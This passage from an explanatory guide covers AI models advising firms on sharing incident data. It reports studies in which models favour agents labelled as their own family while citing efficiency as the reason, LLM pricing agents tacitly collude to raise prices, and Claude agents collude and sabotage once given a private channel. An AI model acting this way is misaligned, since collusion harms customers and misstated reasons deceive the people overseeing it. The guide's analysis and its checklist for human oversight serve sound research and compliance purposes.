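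If the model recommends sharing in 90% of fresh conversations, the two firms will receive the same recommendation 82% of the time. But if the model advises Firm A to withhold, the chance that it advises Firm B to share is still 90%. Once Firm A knows how often the model recommends sharing, it learns nothing more about Firm B's recommendation from its own.

Firm A can still learn something by asking the model the question that Firm B is likely to ask, which can help in a long relationship. Suppose the model recommends conditional cooperation in 80% of conversations and Firm B's managers follow its advice 90% of the time. Firm A can then estimate p at about 72%, which is enough to justify sharing at δ = 0.5. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well Firm A guesses Firm B's prompt, because different instructions could produce different advice.

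In a one-off exchange, the same knowledge doesn't help the firms cooperate. If Firm A learns that Firm B will probably share, Firm A still gains 2 by withholding, and Firm B can reason the same way. Even if both firms' models always give the same advice, that doesn't secure cooperation, because each manager sees the recommendation before acting and can ignore it. To benefit from the matching advice, both firms would have to commit in advance to following it, which would make the model a mediator.

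Models don't always make this distinction. In the more than 200,000 decisions that Za and colleagues analysed, cooperation depended on whether a model inferred that the other player's choices were correlated with its own. That is a poor basis for advising two managers, who may decide differently even when they get the same advice.

The inference also depends on what "similar" means. If a similarity score is the probability that Firm B makes the same choice as Firm A, sharing once pays above 70%, as an earlier section showed. Kundu and colleagues propose a different reading, in which both players begin with the same plan and the score is the chance that the other will join in if one of them departs from it. For two firms that both plan to withhold, switching to sharing then has an expected payoff of

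5b − 2

where b is the score, so sharing pays above 40%. At a score of 50%, the two readings give opposite advice. Models are also poor judges of the score. When Kundu and colleagues had them assess another model's written reasoning, they consistently rated themselves as highly similar to it. Gemini, Grok and Qwen even cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. It is safer to leave any mention of the other firm's model out of the prompt.

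Cassel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, give another reason to leave it out. They tested five models in seven realistic settings for what they call welfare regard, meaning behaviour that appears to take another model's welfare into account. In one setting, a model that had filled a queue for computing time could give up places to another agent. In others, it could comfort a subagent after hostile comments or add protections to an experiment on another model.

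Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own family, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse. The researchers swapped labels in a procurement task to separate the effect of the name on Claude from that of the model behind it, and only the name had a clear effect. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of trials when it was labelled as Opus 4.8, and to the real Opus 4.8 in 15% when it was labelled as GPT-5.5.

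A firm that relied on the model's explanations could easily miss this bias. Claude cited efficiency in 76% of the sessions where it gave resources to a supposed Claude, and the need to focus on its own task in 87% of those where it kept them from other models. Its stated estimates of the other models' abilities didn't explain the difference either, since it rated Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 about equally.

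The results apply only to the versions tested and may not carry over to incident records. The favouritism was close to zero in two of the seven settings and didn't replicate in a third. But if a label did change a delegate's behaviour as much in a one-off exchange, Firm A would share 36 percentage points more often and lose 2 each time, or about 0.7 per exchange on average. Firm B could also claim to use the same model even if it didn't. Cassel and colleagues raise a similar concern about a lender whose agent gives less credit to customers represented by a rival model. Firm A's delegate doesn't need to know which model Firm B uses, though Firm A's people may.

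Sharing an adviser also means that if the model's analysis of the game is wrong, both firms receive the same bad advice, and neither has a second opinion that might expose the mistake.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

The two-firm table shows payoffs only for the two firms. This is often harmless when the firms share incident records, because customers also benefit when both firms block more attacks. If the firms shared their future prices instead, their payoffs could look much the same while their customers paid more.

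Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied a simulated market in which this happens. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm considers only the current period, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. If the firms can choose only between those two prices, they earn the following profits per period, calculated from the researchers' demand formula.

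| | Firm B charges 1.92 | Firm B charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A charges 1.92** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **Firm A charges 1.47** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and charging 1.92 is the cooperative choice. If both firms cooperate, together they earn about 23 more than if both defect. Their customers lose about 39, counting both the higher price and the purchases they no longer make. A model that leans towards collaboration or plays tit-for-tat well would therefore be a good partner for Firm B but would harm customers.

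In the experiment, an agent based on GPT-4 set each firm's price. It could choose any price and saw the prices from up to 100 past periods. The agents weren't given the demand formula or told that their competitor was a program, and they could communicate only through prices. They were instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion of colluding. Fish and colleagues did 21 runs of 300 periods with each of two versions of the prompt.

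Both versions of the prompt led to prices above the competitive level, though a manager might regard the wording of either as harmless. The version that told the agent not to undermine profitability brought total profits close to a monopolist's. The version that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more led to lower prices than the first.

The agents behaved much like conditional cooperators, responding to a price cut with cuts that faded over several periods. To test why they avoided cutting prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, after which the agent set substantially higher prices. This experiment is better evidence than the agents' own plans, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in those plans mentioned a price war. Avoiding a price war can't be the whole explanation, because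 some prices rose above the monopoly level, which isn't in the firms' interest either.

The effect also appeared with the newer GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, but it weakens as the number of sellers grows. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that when agents valued future profits, prices rose 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Agents that valued only current profits priced competitively. Markets with only two or three firms are therefore the most worrying, and firms in those markets can also most easily arrange to share data.

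Whether using different algorithms prevents collusion may depend on which ones are combined. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, language models paired with an older type of learning algorithm stayed near competitive prices for 1,000 periods. But Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when the firms used different pricing agents.

Models can also collude by dividing a market between them, as agents did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when they chose how much of several goods to sell. In an experiment described in the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure from an authority figure increased it. According to the survey, reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion, because in one study the model that reasoned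 most faithfully still kept prices above the competitive level.

Copies of one model may collude with little encouragement. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents, and according to Cassel and colleagues, collusion began almost immediately once the agents had a private channel. Most evidence on pricing comes from simulated markets, so it can't show how often models collude in real ones. It is still a good reason to keep any model that advises on data sharing away from pricing, because something it learns from Firm B's records could otherwise influence Firm A's prices.

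### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans firms from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Firms that separately arrive at high prices haven't necessarily broken it, which makes collusion between independent pricing agents hard to prosecute. Exchanging sensitive information is riskier because the exchange can be evidence of an agreement or unlawful in itself.

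American firms have less official guidance on collaborating with competitors than they used to. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines in 2000, including "safety zones" for low-risk arrangements, but withdrew them in 2024. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the agencies now judge each case on general antitrust principles. They have asked for comments on possible new guidance, including on algorithmic pricing and data sharing. They were still working on it in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts what the guidance should cover.

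The two firms' exchange is among the safer kinds. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the agencies have suggested that properly structured sharing of technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to be a problem. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also included an antitrust exemption for such sharing, but the act had an expiry date, so the firms should check whether it is in force. Neither protection would cover prices or sales plans included in an incident report.

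Sharing information through a third party doesn't make it safe. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* describes the Justice Department's case against Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers and sent them reports. The department alleged that the reports helped the producers raise prices and cut output, and the case ended in a settlement. A language model that pools two firms' confidential data could create the same problem.

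Shared pricing software has attracted the most attention. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the government accused it of basing those recommendations on competing landlords' private data. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, while a court allowed several states to pursue their own claims. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, specifically bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade.

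Companies can't blame their pricing software, according to Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division. In a speech that Fish and colleagues quote, he said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He has told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go.

European Union rules go somewhat further, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Firms can therefore break the law by knowingly coordinating, even if they promise nothing. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, exchanging future pricing intentions can be illegal even without proof that prices rose. The guidelines also cover indirect exchanges through a shared algorithm, and a firm is liable under them for its algorithm much as it would be for an employee.

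In the 2016 Eturas case, the operator of a booking system used by several travel agencies sent them a message about limiting discounts, then built the limit into the software. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they had distanced themselves from it. A firm that learns its adviser is coordinating prices therefore shouldn't keep using it without objecting.

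For incident records, the NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity requires EU member states to let companies exchange threat information voluntarily. Companies must still comply with competition and data-protection law when they do, and incident records often contain personal data, such as users' internet addresses.

Under either system, two firms probably don't make an agreement merely by subscribing separately to the same chatbot. The legal risk grows if the service pools their confidential data or if they promise each other to follow its output. This risk also limits how open the firms should be about their models. Telling Firm B how a model will respond to a late incident report can build trust, but telling it how a model will respond to a price cut could look like an offer to collude. For this reason, a law firm cited by Fish and colleagues advises against disclosing anything publicly about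 pricing algorithms.

### A checklist for the decision

If the two firms expect about five quarters together, a model can help them plan the exchange, but a person should decide whether to begin it. Sending records is irreversible, and Firm A's people are more likely than the model to know the important facts about Firm B. The model can settle narrow questions under rules that both firms have accepted, such as whether a file meets their definition of an incident report. With a short horizon, its most useful advice would be about how to change the deal.

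| Task | Model | People | Written contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the game | Draft the payoff table and list missing facts | Supply the costs, δ and p, and correct the table | Leave the end date open |
| Set the aim | Ask if the prompt doesn't state one | Decide how much Firm B's money counts | State the purpose of the exchange |
| Protect outsiders | Flag prices, sales plans and personal data in draft files | Have a lawyer decide what may leave the firm | List what the firms may send, and ban its use in pricing |
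| Test the advice | Answer reworded versions and versions with different payoffs | Reject the model if wording changes its answer or payoffs don't | – |
| Forecast Firm B's choice | Give one forecast if Firm A shares and one if it withholds | Compare both with Firm B's record | Give each firm a way to check what the other sends |
| Choose | Recommend an option and show the thresholds | Write down an answer first, then decide and sign | Name the person responsible at each firm |
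| Make the exchange | Check each file against the agreed definition | Review rejected files | Release both files or neither, and limit resubmissions |
| Handle a missing report | Draft a question to Firm B | Find out whether it was an accident | Set a grace period, a way to resume and a penalty of more than 2 |
| Replace the model | Repeat the tests | Approve the new version | Keep the sharing rule the same |
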